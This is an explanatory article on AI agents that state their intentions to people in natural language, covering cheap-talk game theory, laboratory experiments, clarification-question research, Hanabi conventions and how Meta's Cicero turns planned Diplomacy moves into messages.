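# AI agents that state their intentions to people in natural language, and what this does for cooperation

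## What a statement of intention is, and when words alone can produce cooperation

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that chooses and carries out actions, such as booking a flight, editing a company's files or bidding in an auction, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned from text to produce and interpret language. Such an agent can tell people in ordinary words what it is about to do and interpret what they write back about their own plans. It can therefore be a partner in work that used to need two people who could talk, such as dividing up a job or agreeing on a price. Whether people can rely on what the agent says is partly an old question. Economists worked out much of what words can achieve between self-interested parties well before machines could hold a conversation,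 and their theory does not require the speaker to be human.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for bringing that theory into AI research. They observed that machine learning had concentrated on games like chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. They proposed work on four abilities: understanding other parties, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and rules. They also distinguished "vertical" problems from "horizontal" ones. The vertical problem, which AI alignment usually studies, is getting an agent to do what its principal (the person or organization it acts for) wants. Horizontal problems arise between several principals whose wishes all count, and there bargaining, credible communication and trust matter most. A person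 reading an agent's message about its plans may be its principal or someone on the other side.

### "I will", "I expect to" and "I promise to"

An agent's intention is the action or plan it is set to carry out. It differs from a wish, which can be for something the agent has no plan to bring about, and from a forecast, which can be about something outside the agent's control. An agent doesn't need a mind to have an intention in this sense, so a sequence of steps that a program is about to execute counts as one.

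Suppose you ask a neighbor for a lift to the airport. "I expect to be driving that way at six" is a forecast. If it turns out wrong, the neighbor misjudged but hasn't let you down. "I will drive you at six" is a statement of intention, a message about what the speaker will do. It can fail because the neighbor never meant it or later changed their mind. "I promise to drive you at six" is a statement of intention that also gives you a claim to the lift. If the neighbor doesn't come, they owe you at least an apology.

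People often hear "I will" as a promise. This is usually harmless when the speaker is a person, because the speaker knows it will be heard that way. It is riskier when the speaker is a machine. An airline's AI agent may write "I will rebook you tonight" when no part of the system will run tonight.

### Three games in which good will is not enough

Cooperation can fail between parties who wish each other well. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two researchers choosing a problem to work on. One is happy with either problem as long as they work together, and the other strictly prefers one of the two. If the first researcher knows which problem the other prefers, both will choose it, and neither needs to announce a choice. If not, they may end up working on different problems, which is worse for both.

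In other situations, both sides fully know each other's payoffs and can still fail to cooperate. The table compares three games from Dafoe and colleagues. Each cell lists your payoff first and your partner's second. Cooperating means hunting stag in the Stag Hunt, staying loyal in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and swerving in Chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other.

| | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
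| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| You cooperate, your partner does not | −1.2, 0 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| You do not, your partner does | 0, −1.2 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Neither cooperates | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the Stag Hunt, catching a stag takes two hunters, while anyone can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag pays you 1 if your partner also hunts stag and −1.2 if not, and hunting hare always pays 0. If your partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag pays you an average of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1.2), or 2.2*p* − 1.2. So you should hunt stag only if *p* is at least 6/11, about 55%. Two hunters who know they both prefer the stag will still hunt hares if each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other will hunt stag.

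Now your partner announces, "I'm hunting stag." How much this should raise your estimate that they will hunt stag depends on how much more often stag hunters say it than hare hunters do. Suppose partners who are going to hunt stag make the announcement 90% of the time, and those who are going to hunt hare make it 30% of the time. If your estimate was 40%, it rises to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3), or 67%, which is high enough for you to hunt stag. If hare hunters made the announcement 60% of the time, your estimate would reach only 50%, and you would still hunt hare. For the announcement to change your choice when you start from 40%, stag hunters must be at least 1.8 times as likely as hare hunters to make it.

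In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same announcement doesn't change your best choice. If your partner cooperates with probability *p*, your expected payoff is 1.5*p* − 0.5 if you cooperate and 1.5*p* if you defect, so defecting is better by 0.5 whatever *p* is. Fully believing the speaker raises the payoff you expect but gives you no reason to cooperate, and the speaker has no reason to follow through either. The solution Dafoe and colleagues describe is a conditional commitment to cooperate if and only if the other player does. This requires a commitment device, meaning anything that removes the option of breaking a promise or penalizes breaking it.

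Chicken lies between the two. If the other driver swerves with probability *p*, swerving gives you 0.5 + 0.5*p* and driving straight gives you 1.5*p*, so swerving is better whenever you think the other driver is more likely than not to go straight. Your best choice depends on what you expect the other to do, as it does in the Stag Hunt, and a driver who announces "I'm going straight" and is believed gets 1.5. But both drivers want to make that announcement. Even a driver who secretly plans to swerve wants to be believed, because that raises the bluffer's payoff from 0.5 to 1. The hearer does well to pretend not to have heard. Chicken also shows that the ability to commit credibly can be used to coerce, since whoever does so first can force the other to give way.

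### When a hearer should believe cheap talk

Economists call messages cheap talk when sending them has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and they bind nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can still be informative, even though lying is as easy as telling the truth. People act on what they hear, and where interests overlap, a misled hearer's mistake hurts the speaker too. In their example, a company wants to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the company believes her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

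*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes cases where the two sides' interests partly align. In its model, a better-informed sender describes a quantity to a receiver, who then acts. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, the sender reports only a range within which the quantity lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better in the best such equilibrium when the two sides' preferences are closer.

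For example, a supplier knows how long a delivery will take, anything from 0 to 10 days with equal likelihood, and wants the customer to plan for one day more than the truth. Each side is worse off the further the plan is from the one it wants, equally in either direction, and larger errors matter more. An exact figure can't be credible, because if the supplier added a day, the customer would subtract it, and the supplier would then add two. But two vague messages can be credible, "under three days" and "over three days". The customer plans for the middle of the range, which is 1.5 days after the first message and 6.5 after the second. A supplier who needs exactly 3 days wants the customer to plan for 4, which is halfway between those plans, so either message suits it equally. Faster suppliers do better with the first message and slower ones with the second, so the supplier never gains by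 lying. If the supplier wants only half a day extra, three ranges are possible. If it wants two and a half days extra or more, the customer can learn nothing from words alone.

Stating an intention can also change what the speaker then wants to do. Farrell and Rabin imagine Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and have several restaurants to choose from. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." She wants Roberto to believe this only if it is true, because otherwise he would turn up at the wrong place. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signaling. The message is also self-committing, because once she thinks he believes her, she will want to go there. Farrell had put this second property at the center of his account. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "I will cooperate" is neither self-signaling nor self-committing. In Chicken, "I'm going straight" is self-committing but not self-signaling.

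The disputed case is a message that commits the speaker but may be insincere. The game theorist Robert Aumann constructed one in 1990 by changing the payoffs in the Stag Hunt. Two stag hunters get 9 each and two rabbit hunters get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, he gets 0, and the rabbit hunter gets 8 because no one competes for the rabbits. A player who plans to hunt rabbits therefore gains from convincing the other to hunt stag, so everyone would say "stag" and the message would carry no information about the speaker's plan. Hunting stag also requires more confidence than in the table above, since it is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 7/8 likely to do the same. According to Lo's *Language and Coordination Games* (2007), Farrell thought a hearer should believe a self-committing statement, while Aumann required it to be self-signaling as well. Farrell and Rabin took the objection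 seriously but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

In the version by Dafoe and colleagues, a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the partner does. A player who plans to hunt hare therefore gains nothing by falsely saying "stag", so Aumann's objection does not apply. This small difference in payoffs matters a lot in laboratory experiments.

### What people do after an announcement

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had students at the University of Manchester play both kinds of Stag Hunt for money, ten rounds each, with a new partner every round. In some sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" with one of the two options. In the game where a player who chose the safe option was indifferent to the partner's choice, pairs reached the better outcome 70% of the time with messages and 2% without. In Aumann's version,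 the figures were 18.5% and 5.5%. Players made much the same announcements in both games, but those who announced the risky option went on to choose it 87% of the time in the first game and 45% in Aumann's, so hearers were right to doubt the announcement in Aumann's game.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got a much more favorable result for talk in Aumann's type of game. One player in each pair marked a slip of paper reading "I intend to play" A or B, and the other player read it. Pairs reached the better outcome 86% of the time, compared with 13% to 21% without messages. The result held even in a version that required the same 7/8 confidence as the Manchester game, so the riskiness of the payoffs can't explain the gap between the two experiments. The gap may come from having one speaker instead of two, or from the handwritten slip, but the designs differ in too many ways to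 tell.

Charness also ran two checks that bear on machine speakers. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, 79% of senders announced cooperation but only 12% of those senders cooperated, so the written message did not bind them by itself. Farrell and Rabin note other evidence, however, that people often treat a Prisoner's Dilemma with moderate stakes as a coordination game and want to cooperate if the other side will. In the second check, senders had to fix their action before writing the message, and behavior moved toward Aumann's prediction. Farrell had expected this, because a speaker who has already decided chooses words only for their effect. In people this order is a matter of psychology, but the builder of an AI agent can choose whether the program settles on a plan before or after it composes the message.

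Even honest talk does not guarantee cooperation. Clark and colleagues tested a third game in which players had every incentive to announce their choices truthfully. About half the announcements named the safe option, and play settled on the worse outcome, although the players could have used their announcements to agree on the better one.

LLM agents also do not simply behave as the theory predicts. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had copies of four small open models play repeated games against each other, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. Messages cut the rate at which agents switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%, and raised joint cooperative play by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game, including in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This does not refute the theory, because cooperation can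 be in a player's interest when a repeated game has an unknown length. Without messages, however, two of the four models behaved oddly, switching actions in more than 90% of rounds even in a game where one action was always better. The messages seem to have steadied erratic behavior more than they informed strategic players, and results from models this small may not carry over to the strongest current ones.

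### Common ground

Everything so far assumes that speaker and hearer attach the same meaning to the words. Game theory alone doesn't guarantee this, because there is always an equilibrium in which the hearer ignores every message and the speaker, knowing that, sends meaningless ones. Farrell and Rabin argue that people who share a language don't behave like this. Hearers start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

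Common ground, the background knowledge that speaker and hearer share and know they share, makes the literal meaning available. According to *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term into the study of language use in his 1967 lectures. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) illustrates the idea with two pianists playing a duet. They have to play the same piece and match each other's entrances, loudness and tempo as they go, and they can't begin without a lot of shared information.

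Common ground is what people share and know they share. If a town has two stations and you and I both have the north one in mind, "I'll meet you at the station" may still fail, because either of us may doubt that the other means that one and go to check the south one. Tasks also vary in how much common ground they need. Scuba divers get by with a few hand signs, each with one exact meaning. Dafoe and colleagues contrast these with American Sign Language, which is ambiguous and open-ended and can therefore serve for almost anything. An LLM has most of a person's vocabulary and general knowledge, but it lacks the history of a particular team unless someone supplies it, so an agent's "I'll handle the usual follow-up" can mislead a colleague without containing anything false.

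### Fixed languages, menus and free text

Before LLMs, designers of software agents avoided the problem by fixing the common ground in advance. Labrou, Finin and Peng described two fully specified languages of this kind, KQML and the language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body. The FIPA (2002) standard lists 22 message types, including "request", "propose", "refuse" and "agree", and defines each in formal logic. In one example, an agent requests that another deliver box017 to location 12 19, and the second agent replies with "agree" and the condition that the order has low priority.

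As the standard defines it, "agree" is purely a statement of intention. The sender tells the receiver that it intends to perform the action once the stated condition holds, and it may send the message only if it believes it has that intention. The receiver comes to believe that the sender intends to act, but gains no right to the action. Similarly, under the standard, an agent that asks another to stop an action has no guarantee that the other will comply.

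Exact definitions did not make the messages verifiable. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh argued that definitions based on beliefs and intentions do not suit agents built by different makers, because nobody can determine those inner states uniformly across them. In practice, agents from different vendors could not talk to each other at all, and Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, proposed basing the languages on social interaction, which outsiders can observe.

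People usually chose from a menu of ready-made messages. In the Manchester experiment, for example, they completed "I intend to choose" with one of two entries. Stone's *Communication and Competitions* compares the options designers had before LLMs. A formal negotiation language can make messages binding, which avoids problems of trust, but good rules for it are hard to design. Natural language restricted to a narrow task is easiest for human players, but it greatly limits what the system can handle.

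Free text removes most of that restriction. An agent can write, "I'll hold the hall until four if you confirm the numbers by three, because the caterer closes at five." The proposal doesn't have to be on a list. Because the agent gives its reason, the hearer can judge whether the plan will still hold if circumstances change, and can suggest a different caterer. FIPA's "agree" message can also include a condition, but only one that both programs can already parse.

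Intentions stated in natural language often lack a fixed meaning that someone can check. A program can compare the formal statement "deliver box017 to location 12 19" with the warehouse record and report whether they match. "I'll get your box over to you soon" doesn't specify which box, where or by when, so a speaker who fails to deliver can usually find an interpretation under which they kept their word.

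An agent that is to cooperate with people in free text therefore has several jobs, and it can do one well and still fail at the next:

- Understanding what a person intends. Success means that the agent's reading matches what the person would confirm, and that it asks when the words leave the matter open.
- Putting its own plan into words, so that the message describes the plan it is set to carry out and the hearer understands it that way.
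- Acting as announced. The measure is the say-do gap, the share of cases in which an agent's action differs from what it said it would do, and people need to know how large it is.
- Talking with people during a shared task, where the pair should do better with the talk than without it.
- Estimating whom to trust, so that reliance on a partner follows the partner's actual record.
- Making promises that bind, which requires that the agent can keep them and that breaking them is impossible or costs more than it brings in.
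- Negotiating a deal that leaves each side better off than no deal, without giving away what the agent's principal would have kept.
- Helping a group decide or vote, with an outcome that reflects the views its members hold.

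## Understanding what a person intends

A manager writes to her AI agent, "Cancel my Thursday meeting." Her calendar shows two meetings that day, a budget review and a lunch with a supplier. Before acting, the agent needs to work out what she could mean and how likely each possibility is. It can then act on the most likely one, ask her, or act and tell her what it assumed. Whether people do what they say is a separate question, about trust.

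### Act, ask or state an assumption

Bayes's rule gives the probability of each reading of a request. A reading is more probable if the person often wants such a thing, and if someone who wanted it would be likely to choose those words. Suppose a manager asks an agent to cancel "my Thursday meeting" when she has both a review and a lunch that day. She cancels reviews and lunches equally often. She would write "my Thursday meeting" 70% of the time if she meant the review, but only 30% of the time if she meant the lunch, because she usually calls a lunch "lunch". The probability is therefore 70% that she means the review and 30% that she means the lunch.

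Suppose a person asks an agent to cancel a meeting, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance she means the review. If canceling the wrong meeting does 10 units of harm and asking her a question does 1, canceling the review without asking does 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of harm on average, so the agent should ask. If she had complained an hour earlier that the budget figures weren't ready, the chance that she means the review might be 95%. Acting would then do 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units of harm on average, and the question would not be worth her time. With these numbers, asking is better whenever the chance of error is above 10%. If a mistake did 1,000 units of harm, asking would be better above 0.1%.

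This assumes that her answer is right. *CAPTURE* (2026) adds the risk of a wrong answer to the fixed penalty for asking. If she misreads the question 5% of the time, the total penalty for asking is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the agent should ask only if its own chance of error is above 15%.

The agent could also write, "I'll cancel the budget review at noon unless you tell me otherwise." If she always sees this in time and a correction means a loss of 2 for her, the average loss at 70/30 is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is lower than the loss from asking. If she misses half of such messages, the average loss is 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.8, and asking is better again.

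In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, an assistant that uses an LLM to weigh the benefit of a clarifying question against the burden of asking it. In their question-answering test, the LLM proposes five readings of a request and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts five questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how much each answer would improve the result. REVOIR asks a question only if the estimated improvement outweighs the burden.

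In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when it had examples from other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Always asking scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR. When simulated users in the question-answering test could correct wrong answers, REVOIR needed the fewest questions and corrections in total.

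### Choosing a question by expected information gain

A common way to choose a question is by its expected information gain, meaning how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the person's goal. Entropy, written H, measures that uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for two equally likely readings and 0 for certainty. For a goal G, a conversation so far x, a question Q and an answer A:

expected information gain = average over possible answers of [H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A)]

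If the probabilities that the person means each of two meetings are 70% and 30%, the entropy is 0.88 bits, and the answer to "Which of the two meetings?" removes all of it. At 95% and 5%, the answer can remove only 0.29 bits.

When goals are open-ended, computing this exactly would mean summing over every possible goal and answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small LLM with a substitute. They knew the user's true goal during training, so they could check how probable the model rated the text of that goal before and after each exchange:

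reward = log P(true goal | x, Q, A) − log P(true goal | x)

Each term in the reward is divided by the length of the goal text. Without that division, an exchange that raises the probability of the true goal from 30% to 90% earns 1.1, a distracting one that lowers it to 20% earns −0.4, and not asking earns 0. The simulated user revealed information only in reply to specific questions. If it had volunteered more, vague questions would also have earned high rewards.

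The tests used simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% without the trained questioner to 27.3% with it, and each task took an average of 0.3 more steps. Using an untrained model almost five times as large in its place lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. As the limit on questions increased, success peaked and then leveled off or fell.

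The gain is small, perhaps because misunderstanding causes few of the failures. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with no questions, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and only 18.0% when it had the user's full goal from the start, so most of its failures had other causes. Training the questioner also requires a known true goal, which real users rarely supply.

### Questions whose answers change nothing

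Information gain is flawed because it counts uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision. Suppose the manager's agent also doesn't know whether she is canceling because of illness or travel, and thinks both equally likely. Asking about the reason would gain 1 bit, more than asking which meeting she means. But if the agent would do the same thing either way, the answer wouldn't help it decide. *Value of Information* (2026) instead scores a question by how much it should improve the decision, minus a penalty for asking. Asking which meeting she means scores 3 − 1 = 2, and asking about the reason scores 0 − 1 = −1. In the question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that methods aimed only at reducing uncertainty came close to REVOIR in correctness but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with one of the models.

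Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured how often agents ask useful questions. They wrote 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff, in which the agent had incomplete records and an "operator" knew the missing facts. In one task, vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. The first fact changed the best plan and the second did not, though they sound equally important. Tang and colleagues call the second kind of fact a twin. They computed the value of each fact as its regret:

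regret = the smallest loss any single plan can guarantee, whether or not the fact holds

Regret is zero if the same plan is best in both cases. In a candy-blending task, using the true price of glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but did not change the best recipe, so asking about the price could not improve the decision.

Of the four LLMs tested, the three that asked questions regularly uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. Plans were scored by loss, from 0 for a perfect plan to 1 for an unusable one. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average loss of 0.03 when it received every fact at the start. When it had to ask, its loss was 0.60, and 58% of its first plans could not be carried out. On one set of large tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of what mattered.

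The scores may understate how much agents would learn in real use, because the operators refused to answer general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a real dispatcher might well answer. A user can check whether an agent wasted a question by writing down what the agent would do after each possible answer and seeing whether the plans are identical.

### Acting on an unstated assumption

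Agents also fail by not asking at all. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models flagged 55% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, no model requested clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous ones, and GPT-4.1 did so on 0.3%. Models generally requested clarification even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

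The models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than these figures suggest. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions but also 62% of the clear ones, so a model's own judgment of ambiguity isn't yet a reliable way to decide when to ask for clarification. The prompt asked for an answer, which may have discouraged questions. A direct answer therefore doesn't show that a model missed the ambiguity.

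Guessing what a person intends can lead to many errors. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) took clear programming tasks and removed the goal, removed a technical requirement, or replaced a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". GPT-4o's code was correct on 89% of the clear tasks and 9% of the altered ones. Accuracy was lowest on tasks with vague terms, at 7%. Reviewers had kept only altered tasks that nobody could solve without making assumptions, so the drop measures how much guessing reduces accuracy when information is missing, not how often information is missing.

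Agents that did ask questions varied in how well they used the user's time. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message and recovered 95% of the missing requirements, averaging 1.5 turns for each. Qwen2.5-Coder asked piecemeal and recovered 64%, averaging 2.4 turns for each.

More reasoning does not reliably lead a model to ask about unclear requests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once they raised its reasoning effort above "low". The model seems to have used the extra reasoning mostly to compose an answer, and little of it to check whether the request was clear.

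An agent's unstated assumptions often show in its actions. If an agent pays a bill from a particular account when no message or record specifies which one to use, it has guessed.

### Goals the person never mentions

A request can seem clear and still omit something important. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a person who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. The person left out part of the goal because they were wrong about what the chatbot knew and would do.

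One way to find such goals is to look at the plan the person expects. If the rent payer expects to use a credit card, using it may be part of the goal. Sikes and Sreedharan tested this on formal planning problems, such as stacking blocks. They showed the models the plan the user had in mind but hid some of the user's goals. No model asked a question unprompted, but the models had little reason to, because they were told directly to list the goals.

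When the researchers told the models to ask questions first, Gemma-4-26B found the complete set of goals in 42% of block-stacking problems, up from 13%, but Qwen3.5-27B did so in 37% of rover problems, down from 52%. Both models also became more likely to add goals the user didn't have. The share of Qwen's answers with such additions rose from 11% to 36%.

Another LLM played the user, and some of its answers were false, including a claim that the list of goals was already complete. These false answers may explain part of the harm, and *CAPTURE* counts the risk of getting them among the drawbacks of asking a question.

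### Users who misspeak, lose patience and change their minds

Most tests of how well agents clarify requests assume that the user has one fixed goal and describes it accurately when asked. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption and altered the opening requests in shopping and customer service tasks, for example by leaving out a requirement or giving a wrong value. Each simulated user had limited patience, and questions and rejected proposals used it up. When it ran out, the agent had to act on what it knew. Users could also change their minds partway through without saying so, sometimes because of a question the agent had asked.

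The best methods that asked questions still outperformed an agent that never asked, succeeding on 58% of shopping tasks against 53%, 72% of retail service tasks against 50%, and 59% of airline tasks against 47%. In retail, asking helped most when the person changed their mind, raising success from 33% to 62%. But even the best methods failed on more than a quarter of tasks, and success was consistently higher when the researchers ran the tasks without changes of mind.

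One of the methods chose questions by expected information gain. On the shopping tasks, it uncovered 48% of the users' hidden intent, more than any other method, but its success rate was only about three percentage points higher than that of the agent that never asked questions.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from a deployed agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between the request and what the user wanted. Those sessions needed more tool calls and received lower ratings. The data are private, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

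If a manager asks an agent to cancel a meeting, then writes, "Actually, move it to Friday," and the agent cancels it anyway, it has acted on a stale goal, one she has dropped. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests for this by treating a request as a list of goals that the user can add to, delete from or replace. The test includes a withdrawn goal only if acting on it would change the score. To find the cause of a particular failure, someone still has to read the conversation and compare the agent's action with each earlier version of the request.

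### Simulated users and real ones

In most of these experiments, an LLM played the user. Tang and colleagues compared simulated users with 19 real people in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a standard simulated user's replies. Agents' first plans were unworkable less often with people (33% against 48%), but their final plans slightly more often (7.6% against 6.1%). Agents had recovered from mistakes more easily with the simulated user.

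Other comparisons had similar results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found simulated users too cooperative and too quick to give complete information, and reported that they seldom object to errors. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found them poor substitutes for real users, especially speakers of African American Vernacular English. That study included real people in four countries. According to a summary in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which LLM simulated the user. Simulation understated performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix the scores.

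*SWE-Together* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Annotators shown pairs of coding sessions mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from chance. But a simulated user can look realistic in a transcript without leading agents into the same failures as a real user. Tang and colleagues address this more directly by fitting the simulator to records of real replies. This roughly halved the difference between simulated and real users on their measures of how users reply.

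### Meaning beyond the literal words

People also reveal what they intend by what they choose to say. Researchers can test for this with the card game Hanabi, because they can calculate exactly what each message literally conveys. Players cooperate to build a pile for each color, from 1 up to 5. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. The players lose a life when one of them plays a card that doesn't fit, and the third such mistake ends the game. The only messages about a player's hand are hints, which name a color or number and point out every matching card. An experienced partner may use a hint that literally means "this card is red" to tell the player to play that card now.

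In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often played cards would fail if hints conveyed only their literal content, then subtracted how often they did fail. Suppose a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is a 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the next cards needed are the red 2 and the blue 4. If eight unseen cards fit the hints, including one red 2 and two blue 4s, the literal chance of failure is 5/8. If players fail less often than that in such positions, they probably learned more from their partner's choice of hints than the literal content.

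| Players | Failures predicted from literal content | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with the AI agent Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| People with the AI agent Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| People with the AI agent Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| AI agents with AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

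Full and Intentional choose hints according to what they want the person to do, and Outer does not. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand, 39% compared with about 36% for the other two. But when people played a card right after a hint, they failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% with the others. As with clarifying questions, the message that removed the most uncertainty was not the most useful one. The difference from Outer also held when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same person's games with different agents, so it was not due only to who played with which agent.

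The gap shows that a partner's choices conveyed extra information, but it doesn't measure how much. It also doesn't prove that the players shared a convention, since a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would produce a gap too. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. The AI pairs could show only a small gap, because 82% of their plays were certain to succeed based on literal information alone. In other AI agents, which were trained in stages to infer more from a partner's moves, the gap rose from 1.6 to 21.7 points.

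People can also make mistakes by reading more into a message than it literally says. When human pairs played cards that no hint had pointed to, they failed 22% of the time, far below the predicted 69%. People with AI partners failed on 84% of such plays, above the predicted 72%. They may have seen signals in the AI's hints that its program had not put there, though the data cannot confirm this.

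## Turning an agent's plan into words: Cicero and its successors

An agent that understands a person's plans still has to tell that person its own. Builders have two main ways to do this. In the first, a planning program chooses an action and a language model then puts the choice into words, so each message is based on a specific plan. In the second, one LLM both writes the messages and chooses the actions, and the only link between them is that it can read its earlier messages when it chooses an action. The second way takes far less work and lets the agent talk about anything, but a message may not be based on any plan.

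The fullest example of the first design is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy with people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works.

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power and compete for 34 supply centers on a map. A player who gets 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players first talk privately in pairs about whatever they like, and then all submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. Every unit is equally strong, so an army that attacks another army alone fails. If a neighbor's unit supports the attack, it succeeds two against one. Players therefore need each other's help, but allies often end up as rivals, and all of the talk is cheap talk because no agreement is binding.

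### How Cicero gets from a plan to a message

One exchange from the paper shows the steps. Cicero, playing England, suggests that it and France both move into the English Channel, which would block both moves and leave the Channel empty. France says no because it needs to move to the Mid-Atlantic to defend against Italy. Cicero replies, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

Before replying, Cicero predicts what France will do. Meta had a record of 125,261 online games between people, 40,408 of them with the players' messages, and used it to train a model that imitates human players. Given the board and the conversation, this model estimates how likely a person would be to make each move. Imitation alone is brittle, because the model may learn accidental links between words and moves. Cicero therefore also considers what each move is worth to the player:

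predicted probability of a move ∝ probability under the imitation model × exp(value of the move / λ)

The value is the player's expected share of the game's points, from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the imitation model counts. Suppose the imitation model gives an 80% chance that France will go to the Mid-Atlantic, as it said, and a 20% chance that it will move to the Channel, which is worth 0.05 more to France. The predicted chance of the Channel move is then 22% with λ at 0.5, 40% with λ at 0.05, and 97% with λ at 0.01. Cicero uses a range of values for λ. It relies less on a stated plan the more the speaker would gain by doing something else, without ever classifying a message as honest or dishonest.

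Cicero then chooses the orders it expects to score highest against those predictions. Bakhtin and colleagues call the planned orders for speaker and hearer together an intent. In the example, the intent is that the English fleet goes from London to the North Sea and the French fleet from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic. For its own half, Cicero always uses the orders it currently plans to play that turn. For the hearer's half, it picks whichever of the hearer's reasonably likely moves would help Cicero most, so it can propose moves to the hearer as well as announce its own.

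A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, turns the intent into a message. It was trained on human messages paired with the intents behind them. The team had to reconstruct those intents, because the records contained only messages and moves, and players sometimes lied. If a player wrote "I'll stay out of Belgium" and then invaded it, training on that pair would teach the model to announce the opposite of its plan. The team therefore trained a second model to infer which moves a message implied, after removing from its training data the 5% of turns most likely to contain lies. The team identified these turns by estimating how likely the other player was to write something like "you lied to me last turn" on the following turn. On a small test set, the inferred moves matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

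Cicero's messages were more often consistent with its plan when its language model was given an intent. Diplomacy experts on the team judged messages for 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. They found 93% consistent with the plan when the model had the intent, 83% when it had only the board and the conversation, and 76% when it had only the conversation.

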